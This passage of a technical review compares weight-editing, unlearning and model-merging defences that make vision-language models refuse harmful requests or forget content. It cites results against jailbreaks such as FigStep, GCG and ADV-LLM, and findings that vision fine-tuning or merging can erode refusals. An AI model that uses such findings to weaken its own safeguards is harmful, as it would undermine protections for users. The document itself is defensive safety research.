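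The image edit matters most when much of the harm is in the picture. In MultiTrust's multimodal group, the text-only edit lowered LLaVA's ASR from 53% to 42%, and adding the image token lowered it to 13%. The same gap appears in the combined set for LLaVA and Qwen.

Fine-tuning on text transfers less well to requests in pictures. When Zong and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on text-only safety examples, the success rate of FigStep, an attack that writes the request in a picture, fell only from 90.4% to 87.0%. With EVA's text-only edit, FigStep's success rate on HarmBench requests fell from 33% to 5%. The starting rates differ partly because Zong and colleagues counted every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, while Wang and colleagues used a classifier to detect harmful content. The contrast still suggests that changing what the model computes for harmful words can change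 its response to those words in pictures, whereas refusal training on typed requests had little effect on it.

### Warnings from factual editing

Research on factual edits raises doubt about what this kind of edit teaches a model. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested nine methods on four datasets and found that the edits tied a name to an answer largely regardless of the words between them. After an edit that changed Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, the models completed both "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" and "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". The result was the same even when the editing sentence itself contained "not".

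EVA also ties a token to a response, so it could make a model refuse "How do I stop someone hacking my account?" Liu and colleagues blame this kind of failure partly on methods that specify when to give the new answer but not when to withhold it. EVA's penalty on harmless inputs partly addresses this. Wang and colleagues compared three ways of measuring the penalty and found modest differences, but their comparison did not include a version without it, so it is unclear how much the penalty contributes.

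General-ability tests can also miss damage. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 factual edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with MEMIT. Accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU fell only from 62.75% to 60.5%. But when the model had to answer questions about unedited facts from retrieved documents that contradicted one another, accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.4%. On Mistral-7B, the same number of MEMIT edits reduced MMLU accuracy to chance, although every edit still registered as successful.

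EVA makes far fewer changes than that, and its general scores rule out a collapse like the one seen in Mistral. The risk is greater with the repeated updates that Wang and colleagues propose for patching against new attacks. In the text-only predecessor, four successive edits did not weaken one another, but drift over longer use needs more study, according to its limitations section. A developer who patches a model every week would need to test whether it still refuses harmful requests and whether other behaviour has changed, such as how it handles conflicting documents.

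### Whether EVA was the first

D'Incà and colleagues published UWM in March 2025, explicitly building on research into model editing, and tested it on CLIP and LLaVA. Wang and colleagues' later description of EVA as the first work to apply model editing as a safety defence for VLMs is therefore too broad.

It is easier to defend the narrower claim that EVA, unlike UWM, writes chosen key-value pairs into a generative VLM to make it refuse jailbreaks. Earlier defences also changed the internal workings of generative VLMs, but they acted on activations. Fu and colleagues projected unsafe components out of the activations, which cut LLaVA-OneVision's ASR on the JailBreakV benchmark from 45.7% to 7.0%. *SGM* (2025) describes suppressing activations linked to toxic content in LLaVA-1.5-7B. It reports that harmful answers to pictures combining generated images with written words fell from 44% to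 6%, which is at least comparable with EVA's fall from 37% to 13% on the same model.

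## Weakening or rescaling components without training

EVA has to find a target output for each harmful key before it can solve for new weights. An editor can skip that step by changing how much some of the model's existing components contribute. *Knowledge Vector Weakening* (Kim, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) did this to make VLMs forget invented people. A later method, Steer2Edit, did it to make a VLM refuse harmful text more often. Neither group tested its method on harmful pictures.

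### How Knowledge Vector Weakening selects and shrinks vectors

Knowledge Vector Weakening (KVW) treats the MLP's down-projection W_down as a store of vectors. Let w_i be column i of that matrix, and let c_i be entry i of the vector that enters it. The MLP's output is then a weighted sum:

v = c_1 w_1 + c_2 w_2 + … + c_m w_m

Kim and colleagues call w_i a knowledge vector and c_i its coefficient. The coefficient changes with the input, while the knowledge vector is a fixed part of the weights.

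KVW runs the forget set through the model and averages each coefficient over the tokens of the answers. It does the same for the retain set, then compares the two averages, C_f and C_r:

A_i = max(0, log(C_f,i / C_r,i))

w_i becomes exp(−γ A_i) × w_i

A vector that is at least as active on the retain set has an A of zero and stays unchanged. The number γ sets how strongly KVW shrinks the others. The logarithm is defined only for a positive ratio, but coefficients in the gated MLPs of current language models can be negative, so an implementation needs a rule for averages with opposite signs.

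The method computes the retain average once, then goes through the forget set in batches and shrinks the vectors after each batch. Suppose one vector is always twice as active on the forget set as on the retain set, and γ is 0.02. Each batch shrinks the vector by only 1.4%, but after 100 batches it has 25% of its original length. A vector that is 10% more active on the forget set keeps 83% of its length.

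Shrinking a vector does not lower its coefficient, because the model computes the coefficient before it uses the vector. The score therefore falls only if edits in earlier layers alter the input, and the total effect depends on both γ and the number of batches. Kim and colleagues searched values of γ from 0.001 to 0.005 on one benchmark and from 0.01 to 0.03 on the other.

*Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier method, MANU, that removes selected neurons completely. KVW instead scales vectors gradually, which lets them keep part of their function.

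### Results on invented people

Both of KVW's benchmarks test knowledge of invented people. CLEAR covers 200 invented people, with about 3,700 images. An answer counts as correct if it contains the key information. MLLMU-Bench has 500 invented profiles and 153 profiles of real celebrities. Its answers are scored by their word overlap with a reference answer.

Kim and colleagues compared KVW with methods that use gradients. Gradient difference and the KL method both train the model to do worse on the forget set. Gradient difference also trains it to do better on the retain set, while the KL method keeps its predictions there close to the original model's. For each method, the researchers used half of the test data to choose the settings that produced the most forgetting while keeping at least 95% of the original retain score. They then evaluated those settings on the other half.

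The table shows accuracy on CLEAR for Qwen2-VL-2B, using the smallest forget set and the first half of the test data. The retrained model's training data excluded the people to be forgotten.

| Method | Forgotten people | Retained people | Real faces | Real-world questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 41% | 43% | 93% | 50% |
| Retrained model | 0% | 54% | 95% | 57% |
| Gradient difference | 14% | 45% | 95% | 51% |
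| KL | 6% | 47% | 93% | 49% |
| Negative preference optimisation | 21% | 43% | 95% | 50% |
| KVW | 0% | 48% | 93% | 55% |

KVW is clearly the best of the unlearning methods here. Its lead is smaller on another CLEAR forget set, where gradient difference reduced accuracy on the forgotten people to 1% in both halves of the test data, and KVW reduced it to 1% and 0%.

On MLLMU-Bench with LLaVA-1.5-7B, the target was the retrained model's score on the forgotten people, since some word overlap remains even without the knowledge. With the smallest forget set, KVW closed 95% and 100% of the gap between the original and retrained models in the two halves. With the two larger sets, it closed between 32% and 76%. In the half where it closed 32%, negative preference optimisation closed 46%. Kim and colleagues' claim that KVW is more consistent than the alternatives is therefore better supported than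 a claim that it always forgets more.

Kim and colleagues cite harmful content as one reason for unlearning, but their tests measure only whether a model identifies people and recalls their details. The model also learned those details in a recent, separate round of fine-tuning. Harmful knowledge from the original training may be spread over more vectors and harder to separate from ordinary knowledge.

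### What KVW saves in computing

KVW needs only forward passes, so it avoids the backward pass and gradient memory that gradient-based unlearning requires. On CLEAR, it used fewer operations per batch, less time and less memory than all the gradient-based methods, and its peak memory was close to that of ordinary use. MMUnlearner, one of those gradient-based methods, used more operations per batch than retraining did.

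Most of the competing methods trained only low-rank additions to the weights, which takes less compute than training the whole model but adds a setting, the rank. In one test, accuracy on the forgotten people after gradient difference was 4% at rank 16 and 18% at a lower rank. Finding a good rank takes repeated training runs. KVW requires a search too, over γ and the first and last layers to edit, and each trial takes another pass through the forget set. It also needs one pass through the whole retain set, which the count of operations per batch doesn't include.

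### Turning an activation direction into a weight change

Activation steering, like CMRM, changes the vectors inside a model each time it runs. *MidSteer* (2026) shows how to build some of these changes into the weights of language models and image generators. Suppose a matrix W produces the output h, and s is a direction of length 1. Multiplying the part of h along s by a number a, and leaving the rest alone, gives the same result as replacing W with:

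W' = (I + (a − 1) s s^T) W

Here I is the identity matrix. Setting a to 0 erases the direction, setting it to −1 reverses the direction, and setting it above 1 amplifies the direction.

Researchers had already strengthened refusal in text-only models by changing their weights. In *Turning the Spell Around*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) estimated a safety direction from a small set of harmful and harmless instructions, then wrote it into every matrix whose output is added to the vector passed from layer to layer. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) reports a change to a single layer of a Llama-2-7B chat model fine-tuned on medical data. Injecting the refusal direction from the model as it was before fine-tuning cut the success rate of GCG, an attack that appends an optimised string of text, from 31% to 4%. But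 the rate on one of the other safety tests rose from 1.4% to 2.8%.

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, instead choose a different strength for each component. A component is either the output projection of one attention head or one column of W_down, which is the same unit as KVW's knowledge vector. The method has four steps:

1. Average a layer's attention or MLP outputs over the model's refusals of harmful requests, and subtract the average over its helpful answers to harmless ones. The difference is the direction v.
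2. For each component W with average input μ, compute g = cos(v, Wμ). This score is positive if the component usually pushes towards refusal and negative if it pushes against it.
3. Set the strength λ = sign(g) × max(|g| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α)). The number ρ limits the overall size of the edit, and α controls how many components stay unchanged.
4. Add ΔW = λ v̂ k̂^T to the component, where v̂ is v scaled to length 1 and k̂ is W^T v scaled to length 1.

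With ρ = 0.3 and α = 0.5, a component changes only if its score is above 0.15 or below −0.15. A score of 0.10 gives a λ of 0, a score of 0.45 gives 2, and a score of −0.21 gives −0.4.

Substituting k̂ into the last step shows that Steer2Edit is also a form of rescaling. It multiplies the part of the component's output along v by 1 + λ/‖W^T v̂‖. If that norm is 4 for two components, a λ of 2 strengthens one component's push towards refusal by 50%, and a λ of −0.4 weakens the other's push away from refusal by 10%.

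The threshold is essential. When Sun and colleagues set α to zero, so that nearly every component changed, Llama-2-7B stopped working properly. It refused only 0.05% of harmful requests, and its average utility fell from 35.5% to 6.3%.

The direction v may partly represent dangerous subject matter as well as refusal, because the refusals all respond to harmful requests and the helpful answers all respond to harmless ones.

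### Steer2Edit on a vision-language model

Sun and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-VL-7B against two attacks, GCG and ADV-LLM. ADV-LLM uses a language model trained to write adversarial endings for harmful requests. The table gives refusal rates under each attack and accuracy on three ordinary tests. The steering column shows results for the strength that gave the highest average refusal rate.

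| Test | Original | Steering | Steer2Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal under GCG | 99.0% | 98.3% | 98.1% |
| Refusal under ADV-LLM | 48.8% | 72.5% | 98.3% |
| Average safety | 73.9% | 85.4% | 98.2% |
| Commonsense questions | 78.3% | 76.9% | 74.2% |
| School mathematics | 86.1% | 84.7% | 85.0% |
| Programming questions | 65.5% | 66.5% | 68.7% |
| Average utility | 76.6% | 76.0% | 76.0% |

The whole gain is on ADV-LLM attacks, because the original model already refused almost every GCG attack. Average utility fell only slightly, but the score on commonsense questions fell by 4.1 points and the score on programming rose by 3.2.

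All these tests used only text, and Sun and colleagues did not change the vision encoder, so the results do not measure how the model responds to harmful images. The earlier experiments by D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini suggest that directions estimated from text can also work on images, though sometimes with severe over-refusal.

Other models lost more ability. On Llama-2-7B, average safety rose from 49.9% to 88.2%, while utility fell from 35.5% to 28.0%. On the 70-billion-parameter version, safety rose from 66.6% to 97.0%, but accuracy in school mathematics fell from 48.3% to 26.9%. Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, rose only from 60.1% to 66.4% on Llama-2-7B. Steering with similar over-refusal achieved an average safety of only 60.5%.

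Sun and colleagues also adapted AlphaEdit, a closed-form method for correcting facts, to edit one MLP layer of Llama-2-7B. This raised safety by 0.4 points. They attribute the small gain to editing only one layer and to a constraint that protects the outputs for harmless inputs. The constraint may matter more, because EVA's text-only predecessor edited only two neighbouring MLP layers of Vicuna-7B and still made attacks succeed far less often.

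### The closest text-only result

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, edited individual weights in text-only models. They paired 25 questions with orders to answer harmfully and with orders to answer properly. They scored each weight by multiplying its magnitude by a measure of how much more active its input was under the harmful orders. They then rescaled the highest-scoring 4% of weights in each matrix, with settings ranging from weakening to sign reversal. Across five models, the average share of sexist answers given on request fell from 57.9% to 24.3%. Adding an instruction to be fair reduced the share to 30.2% without the edit and 11.9% with it.

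The score resembles the one used to select weights for sign reversal in CLIP, but this study adds a control that the CLIP work lacked, which is to edit random weights. In a separate set of edits against lying on request, changing random weights of similar magnitude altered the rate of lying by only 0.3 points. Most of the 4% did not need to be edited. Only 0.1% to 0.8% of the weights had a positive score, and editing those alone produced the same average rate of honest answers on the main benchmark, 85.0%.

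### What the methods need and what they leave behind

| | KVW | Steer2Edit | Text-only edit of individual weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Forget and retain sets with answers | Refusals and helpful answers | 25 pairs of prompts |
| Computation | Forward passes, repeated for each forget batch | Generated answers and forward passes, then a formula | Forward passes, then a formula |
| Known direction | No | Yes | No |
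| Weights changed | Vectors more active on the forget set, in most layers | For safety in text-only models, mainly a few attention heads | 4% of each matrix, of which less than 1% of all weights matter |
| Intended effect | Remove knowledge | Strengthen refusal | Weaken obedience to a kind of order |

Steer2Edit needs a direction, so it only works for behaviour that the model already shows at least sometimes. Harmful pictures are a difficult case. Most models in the study by Li and colleagues rarely refused them when the accompanying question was harmless, so there would be few refusals to average when computing the direction.

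Steer2Edit suppresses harmful answers without trying to remove the knowledge behind them. The text-only edit also leaves the relevant knowledge in place, since a model that stops lying on request still needs that knowledge to answer truthfully.

KVW is meant to remove knowledge, but its results could also mean that the knowledge is only suppressed. It changes only W_down, so the model still computes the coefficients that respond to a forgotten person, and the vectors those coefficients retrieve shrink but never reach zero. Kim and colleagues point out that the edited model described one man's beard and framed award without naming him, while some other methods led to invented names. Leaving out the name is more honest than inventing one, but it does not show whether the name can still be recovered. In *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, Lin, Jia and colleagues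 (2026) found that many unlearning methods hide knowledge that suggestive context or retraining can bring back. They did not test KVW, and they excluded neuron pruning because they classed it as a change made while the model runs.

### Components with several functions

Multiplying a vector w by a factor g changes the layer's output by (g − 1) c(x) w for every input x, where c(x) is the coefficient of w for that input. A stronger edit therefore increases the change for harmless and harmful inputs in the same proportion. The only way to reduce the change for harmless inputs relative to harmful ones is to choose components that harmless inputs use less, and a model may have too few of them.

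In an ablation on CLEAR, KVW without the retain-set comparison still reduced accuracy on the forgotten people to zero, but it also reduced accuracy to zero on the people the model was supposed to remember. Accuracy on real faces stayed at 96%. The model evidently used the same vectors for the forgotten people and the other invented people.

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues found a similar overlap between behaviours. In Llama-3.1-8B, the edit against sexist answers also made the model lie less when ordered to, although none of the prompts used to make the edit concerned lying. They infer that the edit partly weakened general machinery for following such orders. Their edits against lying also lowered the average score on a test of following formatting instructions by 6.2 points, and reduced four models' compliance with legitimate requests for fiction, role-play or counterfactuals by 8 to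 29 points. Part of this drop in compliance follows from the calibration prompts, because every version included requests for false answers inside a story among the behaviours to suppress.

Better reference examples can protect more functions, but only those the examples exercise, and ordinary tests may miss the knowledge holes left elsewhere. Steer2Edit is somewhat more selective in attention heads, where the strength of the change depends on the pattern of the input. An MLP neuron receives a single number, so the edit has no pattern to use. Kim and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of KVW, which scores each vector separately and ignores interactions between them. If knowledge depends on a combination of vectors that are all common in ordinary answers, none will stand out, and no value of γ will remove that knowledge without damaging the rest.

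## Training selected weights and combining whole models

Training with gradients can adjust many weights together to change a chosen result, whereas Knowledge Vector Weakening scores each vector separately. But ordinary fine-tuning changes most of the model and can damage unrelated abilities. To limit the damage, researchers can train only a few layers or neurons, or fine-tune a full copy of the model and add only part of the resulting change to the original. Tests give fairly clear evidence that training only selected weights protects ordinary abilities, but much weaker evidence that those weights contained the unwanted content.

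### One gradient, one layer and one step

Single Layer Unlearning Gradient (SLUG) makes a model stop recognising a chosen person or object. Cai, Tan and Asif (2024), in *Targeted Unlearning with Single Layer Unlearning Gradient*, applied it to CLIP and to models that contain a CLIP encoder. To remove a celebrity, they collected 1,000 to 6,000 captioned pictures of that person as the forget set and about 7,900 other captioned pictures as the retain set. SLUG uses one loss for each set:

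L_forget = mean of 1 − cos(v, t) over the forget set

L_retain = CLIP's original training loss on the retain set

Here v and t are the vectors of a picture and its caption. Raising L_forget separates the person's pictures from their captions. SLUG computes the gradient of each loss once, at the original weights. For a layer with weights θ_l, let g_f be the forget gradient and g_r the retain gradient. The layer gets two scores:

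Importance = ‖g_f‖ / ‖θ_l‖

Alignment = cos(g_f, g_r)

High importance means that a small relative change to the layer has a large effect on the forget set. An alignment near zero means that a small step along g_f barely changes the retain loss.

SLUG drops a layer if another layer has both higher importance and lower alignment. Suppose layer A has an importance of 0.8 and an alignment of 0.3, layer B has 0.5 and 0, and layer C has 0.4 and 0.2. B beats C on both scores, so only A and B remain. SLUG then tries one step in each remaining layer:

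θ_l becomes θ_l + λ g_f

The paper's version of this formula has a minus sign. But under the paper's definition of L_forget, subtracting the gradient would make the person's pictures match their captions better, so the sign should be a plus to achieve the stated aim.

To set the step size λ, SLUG doubles it until the model recognises none of the person's validation pictures, then narrows the range to avoid a larger step than necessary. It keeps the layer and step size that give the lowest accuracy on the person, and breaks ties by accuracy on other pictures. SLUG needs only one round of gradients, but it has to evaluate ten edited models, one per step size, for every layer on the shortlist.

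### What the choice of layer protects

Cai and colleagues compared SLUG's way of choosing layers with others. All the edits in the table reduced CLIP's accuracy on the removed people to zero. The columns show accuracy on ImageNet (images of ordinary objects) and CelebA (images of celebrity faces).

| Layers changed | ImageNet | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1% | 61.4% |
| One, chosen by SLUG | 60.0% | 58.3% |
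| One, by importance alone | 21.0% | 42.0% |
| One, by alignment alone | 31.1% | 54.2% |
| One, at random | 33.4% | 52.9% |
| All | 59.7% | 53.7% |

Changing a random layer also erased the person, so the erasure is no evidence that the chosen layer stored the knowledge. Choosing the layer carefully mattered because it preserved the model's other knowledge. But changing all the layers did almost as well on ImageNet, and SLUG's main advantage was about 5 points on other faces.

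The chosen layer also varied between models. To remove what CLIP had learned about Elon Musk, SLUG edited an attention matrix in the image encoder of one version, an MLP matrix in the image encoder of a larger version, and an attention matrix in the text encoder of a third version.

Cai and colleagues edited the CLIP vision encoder in LLaVA-1.5-7B. They removed ten celebrities, one at a time, and asked each edited model to name the person in 100 pictures. The table gives the average over the ten edits.

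| Test | Original | After SLUG |
|---|---|---|
| Removed person named correctly | 99.5% | 2.8% |
| GQA, questions about pictures | 61.3 | 60.2 |
| MMBench, general ability | 63.0 | 60.0 |
| MME, reasoning | 323.6 | 312.7 |
| MME, perception | 1,481 | 1,296 |

The researchers describe the effect on general ability as minimal. That fits the GQA result, but the perception score fell by 12.5%. The loss varied by person, from 5% for Tom Cruise to 20% for Lady Gaga.

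These tests measure only whether the model can name a face, and the edit leaves the language model's stored information about the person unchanged. The test closest to unsafe content used CLIP alone. In that test, SLUG reduced accuracy to zero on seven object classes, including "revolver" and "rifle", and lowered accuracy on the remaining ImageNet classes by at most about 2 points.

### Selecting and weighting several layers

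Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026), in *RAZOR*, argue that a single-layer edit fails when several layers carry the unwanted content. Their method combines SLUG's two scores into one:

φ = (‖g_f‖ / ‖θ_l‖) × (1 − cos(g_f, g_r))^α

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much alignment affects a layer's score. With α = 1, layers A, B and C from the earlier example score 0.56, 0.50 and 0.32. RAZOR edits every layer that scores above a threshold, so a threshold of 0.4 selects A and B.

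It then changes each selected layer by:

Δθ_l = η_l × (a g_f − g_r − b g_m)

The first term weakens recognition of the target, the second improves performance on the retain set, and the third limits other changes. SLUG uses the retain set only to choose the layer and the step size. For LLaVA, g_m is the gradient of a loss that grows as the model's output scores on neutral questions move away from their original values. The numbers a and b balance the terms, and a binary search finds the step size η_l for each layer. If the edited model does not meet its goals on validation data, RAZOR recalculates the scores and adds the best remaining layer, for up to six rounds.

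An ablation on CLIP supports selecting layers more than it supports adding them gradually. The model chose between a forgotten and a retained label, so guessing would be right about half the time. With full RAZOR, accuracy was 52.5% on forgotten classes and 89% on retained ones. Editing all the layers gave 51% and 78%, while skipping the extra rounds of adding layers gave 53% and 88.8%.

On LLaVA-1.6, RAZOR cut correct naming of ten celebrities from 97.3% to about 2%. Ranjan and colleagues report 2.6% for SLUG and slightly lower general scores, but the two methods' scores probably come from different models. For the seven people covered in both papers, the SLUG scores match, after rounding, those that Cai and colleagues published for the older LLaVA-1.5-7B. RAZOR's advantage over SLUG is better supported on CLIP, where RAZOR had lower accuracy on forgotten classes and higher accuracy on retained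 ones in all three datasets.

RAZOR took 78 seconds to edit the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, while SLUG took 39. RAZOR's edits to CLIP remained effective after CLIP's weights were compressed to 4 bits, with accuracy on forgotten classes rising by only about half a point.

### Training only the safety neurons

Training only selected weights can also strengthen refusal. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* describes a method for handling harmful requests in ten languages. As in Knowledge Vector Weakening, each neuron corresponds to one column of W_down. The method scores each neuron by multiplying the length of that column by the size of the neuron's average activation. In each layer, it selects the neurons that score in the top 3% on harmful requests the model refuses, then drops those that are also in the top 3% on harmless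 inputs.

Training uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a weight matrix W frozen and learns two much smaller matrices, B and A:

W' = W + BA

The method adds such a product to W_gate and W_up, where row i helps compute neuron i. The method blocks the gradient for every row of B that does not belong to a safety neuron. In standard LoRA, B starts at zero, so the blocked rows stay at zero and the corresponding rows of W never change. Training updates 0.03% of the model's parameters, compared with 0.11% for standard LoRA.

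The researchers also trained an equal number of random neurons in the same layers. The table shows the mean ASR of Qwen3-VL-8B over the ten languages.

| Training | Harm mainly in the image | Harm mainly in the text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | 19.6% |
| Random neurons | 7.7% | 7.3% |
| Safety neurons | 6.2% | 5.5% |
| Ordinary LoRA | 7.2% | 6.9% |

Training random neurons achieved 94% of the reduction from training the safety neurons for image risks and 87% for text risks, so most of the gain came from the training examples. The researchers still call the safety neurons irreplaceable as targets for training.

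By contrast, silencing the safety neurons raised ASR to 51% for image risks and 58% for text risks, while silencing random neurons left it at 26% and 21%. These findings are compatible because the original model's refusals may depend on particular neurons, while training can produce new refusals through many others. In Yu and colleagues' training experiment, selected neurons had a much larger advantage over random ones, so the benefit of locating neurons first probably varies with the model and the training method.

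Training only the safety neurons has a clearer benefit for ordinary abilities. On LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, ordinary LoRA lowered the MM-Vet score from 47.1 to 30.0 and the multilingual mathematics score from 59.5 to 48.0, while training only the safety neurons raised them above the original scores, to 51.0 and 63.1. On Qwen3-VL-8B, neither approach lowered the scores. The researchers would need ability scores for the models with random neurons trained to tell whether choosing the right neurons protects these abilities or whether changing fewer neurons is enough.

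The tuned Qwen model refused 2% of the harmless questions in XSTest, up from zero. It also became more resistant to attacks it had not been trained on. ASR fell from 11.7% to 0.2% under ImgJP, which optimises the picture, and from 12.7% to 4.0% under BAP, which optimises both the picture and the text.

### Adding and subtracting task vectors

Instead of restricting training, a developer can let it change the whole model and decide afterwards how much of the change to use. A task vector is the difference between the weights after fine-tuning and the weights before it:

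τ = θ_tuned − θ_start

Adding τ to the starting model gives the fine-tuned model, and adding half of it gives a model halfway between the two. Subtracting τ moves the weights the opposite way. If fine-tuning changes two weights from (1.0, 2.0) to (1.2, 1.7), then τ is (0.2, −0.3), and subtracting it from the starting weights gives (0.8, 2.3).

To weaken a behaviour, a developer can therefore fine-tune a copy of the model to show more of it, then subtract the task vector from the original. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this use against toxic language, stereotypes and harmful content in text models, and says that it leaves core language skills intact. That is hard to guarantee, because fine-tuning on abusive replies also teaches the copy their length and style, and subtracting the vector pushes the original away from those too.

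Combining existing task vectors requires no further training. According to *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026), public sites now host tens of thousands of merged models. The paper also cites evidence that adding skills such as mathematics or coding this way can make an aligned text model less safe. Merging can also repair such damage. *SafeMERGE* (2025) describes merging only the layers degraded by fine-tuning with the matching layers of a safety-tuned model. It reports a better balance of safety and ability than other defences on four text models.

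### How vision training weakened safety

Developers usually build a generative VLM by fine-tuning a language model on images and text, and this can also weaken safety. In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) investigated whether harmful training examples were the cause. They trained LLaMA-2-Chat 7B, a language model that already had safety training, on the image-text data used for LLaVA. Before training, they removed every example that either a text classifier or an image classifier flagged as unsafe.

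The model still became much less safe. Its average ASR on two text benchmarks rose from 10.4% to 54.4% as training went on. On three benchmarks with images, ASR was 96.2%. In one example, the new model gave instructions for counterfeiting when shown a picture of money. Its performance on other text tasks hardly changed, so the loss of safety was not part of a general decline in ability.

Filters miss some harmful examples, but the result is good evidence that safety can decline even when few such examples are present. Part of the decline was that the model became less overcautious. The original LLaMA-2-Chat refused 68% of the XSTest questions that sound alarming but are harmless, while the version with vision refused 19.6%.

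Earlier research on text models had linked layers 6 to 14 to refusal. Lee and colleagues gave harmful questions to the model before and after vision training and compared the activations in each layer. The cosine similarity was close to 1 in the earliest layers, about 0.5 in layers 6 to 14 and about 0.2 in the deepest ones. These results alone are weak evidence about layers 6 to 14, because later layers changed more and changes in each layer carry through to the ones after it.

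Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers froze layers 6 to 14, keeping them fixed during vision training. The model lost less safety and kept its ability with images. Freezing layers 15 to 31, which had changed the most, did not work as well. The benefit was mainly on text benchmarks, and the gains for harmful images were modest. This fits the ten-model study by Li and colleagues, which found text safety neurons but few visual ones.

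The researchers also tried safety training with VLGuard, either mixed into the vision training or added afterwards. MMBench and MME measure ordinary ability with images.

| Training | Text ASR | Image ASR | Harmless requests refused | MMBench | MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-Chat, no vision | 10.4% | – | 68.0% | – | – |
| Vision | 54.4% | 96.2% | 19.6% | 65.3 | 61.2 |
| Vision and safety together | 44.8% | 3.1% | 21.2% | 66.1 | 61.2 |
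| Vision, then safety | 0.7% | 0.7% | 73.2% | 60.1 | 2.0 |

Mixing the data solved most of the problem for images but left text ASR high. Training for safety afterwards made the model very safe, but it refused most of the harmless questions that sound alarming, and its MME score collapsed to 2. MME consists of yes-or-no questions, so guessing would get about half of them right. The low score suggests that the model refused or answered in the wrong form, especially as its MMBench score fell by only 5 points.

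Preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, was gentler but less effective. The researchers tested it on Tulu-2-VL, a similar model with no earlier preference training. Training on text examples alone lowered text ASR from 64.7% to 40.9%, but image ASR only from 95.4% to 90.8%. Training on examples with images lowered them to 19.5% and 14.0% respectively, but raised refusals of harmless questions from 14.4% to 42.0%.

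### Merging a safe model with a capable one

Lee and colleagues proposed merging as a remedy. They used two models, both fine-tuned from the version of LLaMA-2-Chat with vision. One was the very safe model with extra VLGuard training. The other had extra training on conversations about images, which made it more capable but left it unsafe. The merged model is a weighted average:

θ_merged = α θ_safe + (1 − α) θ_capable

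This is equivalent to adding two task vectors to the model from which both started:

θ_merged = θ_vision + α τ_safe + (1 − α) τ_capable

With α = 0.4, the merged model contains 40% of the safety change and 60% of the capability change. Lee and colleagues report that its ASR on both text and image benchmarks was similar to or lower than the safe model's. It kept most of the capable model's ability with images and scored much higher than the safe model on image-ability tests, though it was slightly less able than the other baselines. Two more elaborate merging methods, TIES and DARE, gave slightly lower overall scores than the plain average.

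These results suggest that full safety fine-tuning went further than necessary, since 40% of the change prevented nearly all the harmful answers. The capable model may therefore have contributed less than the method implies. Merging the safe model with the original vision model would test this, because that merge would only shrink the safety change.

The researchers chose α using the average of two scores, one for ability with images and one for safety (100% minus the mean ASR). This average leaves out refusals of harmless requests, which is a serious omission because one of the two models refuses 73% of them. The researchers also chose α on the same benchmarks they used to report results, so the merged model may do somewhat less well on new tests.

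The two models had the same starting point, which probably helped. When Lee and colleagues merged the safe model with Tulu-2-VL, which had a different safety history, ability stayed high but safety declined.

LLaMA-2-Chat dates from 2023, and its figures do not describe current VLMs. All ten newer models that Li and colleagues studied refused most direct harmful requests, so vision training does not have to leave a finished model as unsafe as the one Lee and colleagues built. Most of the ten are still weak against harmful pictures paired with harmless questions.

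Later research has also looked for causes outside the refusal layers. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) examines the distance between the vectors a VLM produces for images and for text, and proposes reducing it during pretraining, before any safety repair.

### Keeping earlier removals in place

A developer may receive new removal requests for as long as a model is in use. Each new edit can partly reverse an earlier one or add to the damage elsewhere. *ICU-Bench* (2026), which tests generative VLMs on sequences of 100 requests, reports that forgotten information can return and that knowledge the model should keep can drift. *Null Space Constrained Contrastive Visual Forgetting for MLLM Unlearning* (2026) reports a gradual loss of such knowledge over just five requests.

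Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CATA*, treat each request as a task vector. CATA stands for conflict-averse task arithmetic. For each request, it fine-tunes the original model on the content to be removed, and then reverses the sign of the weight change:

τ = −(θ_tuned − θ_original)

CATA sets the smallest entries of τ to zero and stores the rest. Whenever a request arrives, it combines all the stored vectors and applies the result to the original model, not to the last edited version.

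Suppose two requests produce these vectors:

τ₁ = (0.6, −0.2, 0.4)

τ₂ = (−0.4, −0.3, 0)

The first entries have opposite signs, so a plain average, (0.1, −0.25, 0.2), cancels most of the change that the first request needs in the first weight. CATA instead adds the entries for each weight, takes the sign of the total, and averages only the entries with that sign. For the first weight, 0.6 − 0.4 is positive, so CATA keeps 0.6 and discards −0.4. Both entries for the second weight are negative, so it averages them. For the third, it uses the only nonzero entry. CATA then multiplies the combined vector, (0.6, −0.25, 0.4), by a strength of 0.7 and adds the result to the original weights.

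This rule favours the larger change, regardless of which came first. If τ₂ began with −0.9, the total would be −0.3, and CATA would keep −0.9. That would move the first weight opposite to the direction the first request needs. Whether earlier removals last therefore has to be tested.

Lin and colleagues removed five ImageNet classes from CLIP, one after another. They measured how much accuracy on each class changed between its removal and the end of the sequence. The table shows the average change for CLIP ViT-B/32, along with final accuracy on the classes the model was supposed to keep.

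| Method | Change after removal | Retained classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 59.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 1.2 points | 44.0% |
| Plain average of task vectors | 4.8 points | 57.8% |
| CATA | 0.0 points | 54.3% |

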